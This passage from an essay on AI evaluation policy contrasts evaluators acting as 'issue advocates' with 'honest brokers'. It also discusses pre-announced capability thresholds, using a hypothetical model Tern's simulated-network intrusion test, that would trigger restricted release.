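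Tran and colleagues use two terms from the study of science policy. An "issue advocate" presents evidence that narrows the choice towards a preferred policy, while an "honest broker" presents evidence that keeps more options open. An evaluator can be useful as an honest broker. In the cyberattack example, it could report that its evidence puts the risk between 0.5% and 5%. That would support a restriction if officials accept the cost and loss estimates and think the risk is near the top of the range, but it would not support a year's delay.

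Leicht suggests that a neutral body could write the recommendations instead of the evaluators, after combining several results. Bommasani and colleagues' blueprint offers another way to divide the work. Before anyone tests Tern, officials could announce that any model that breaks into more than half of a set of realistic simulated networks will go only to vetted customers for six months. The evaluator would then report whether Tern had met that condition. If it had, officials would have to act or explain publicly why they hadn't. The evaluator would also need the right to report that the test was too flawed to decide the question, because otherwise an unrealistic password in the simulated networks could trigger a national restriction.
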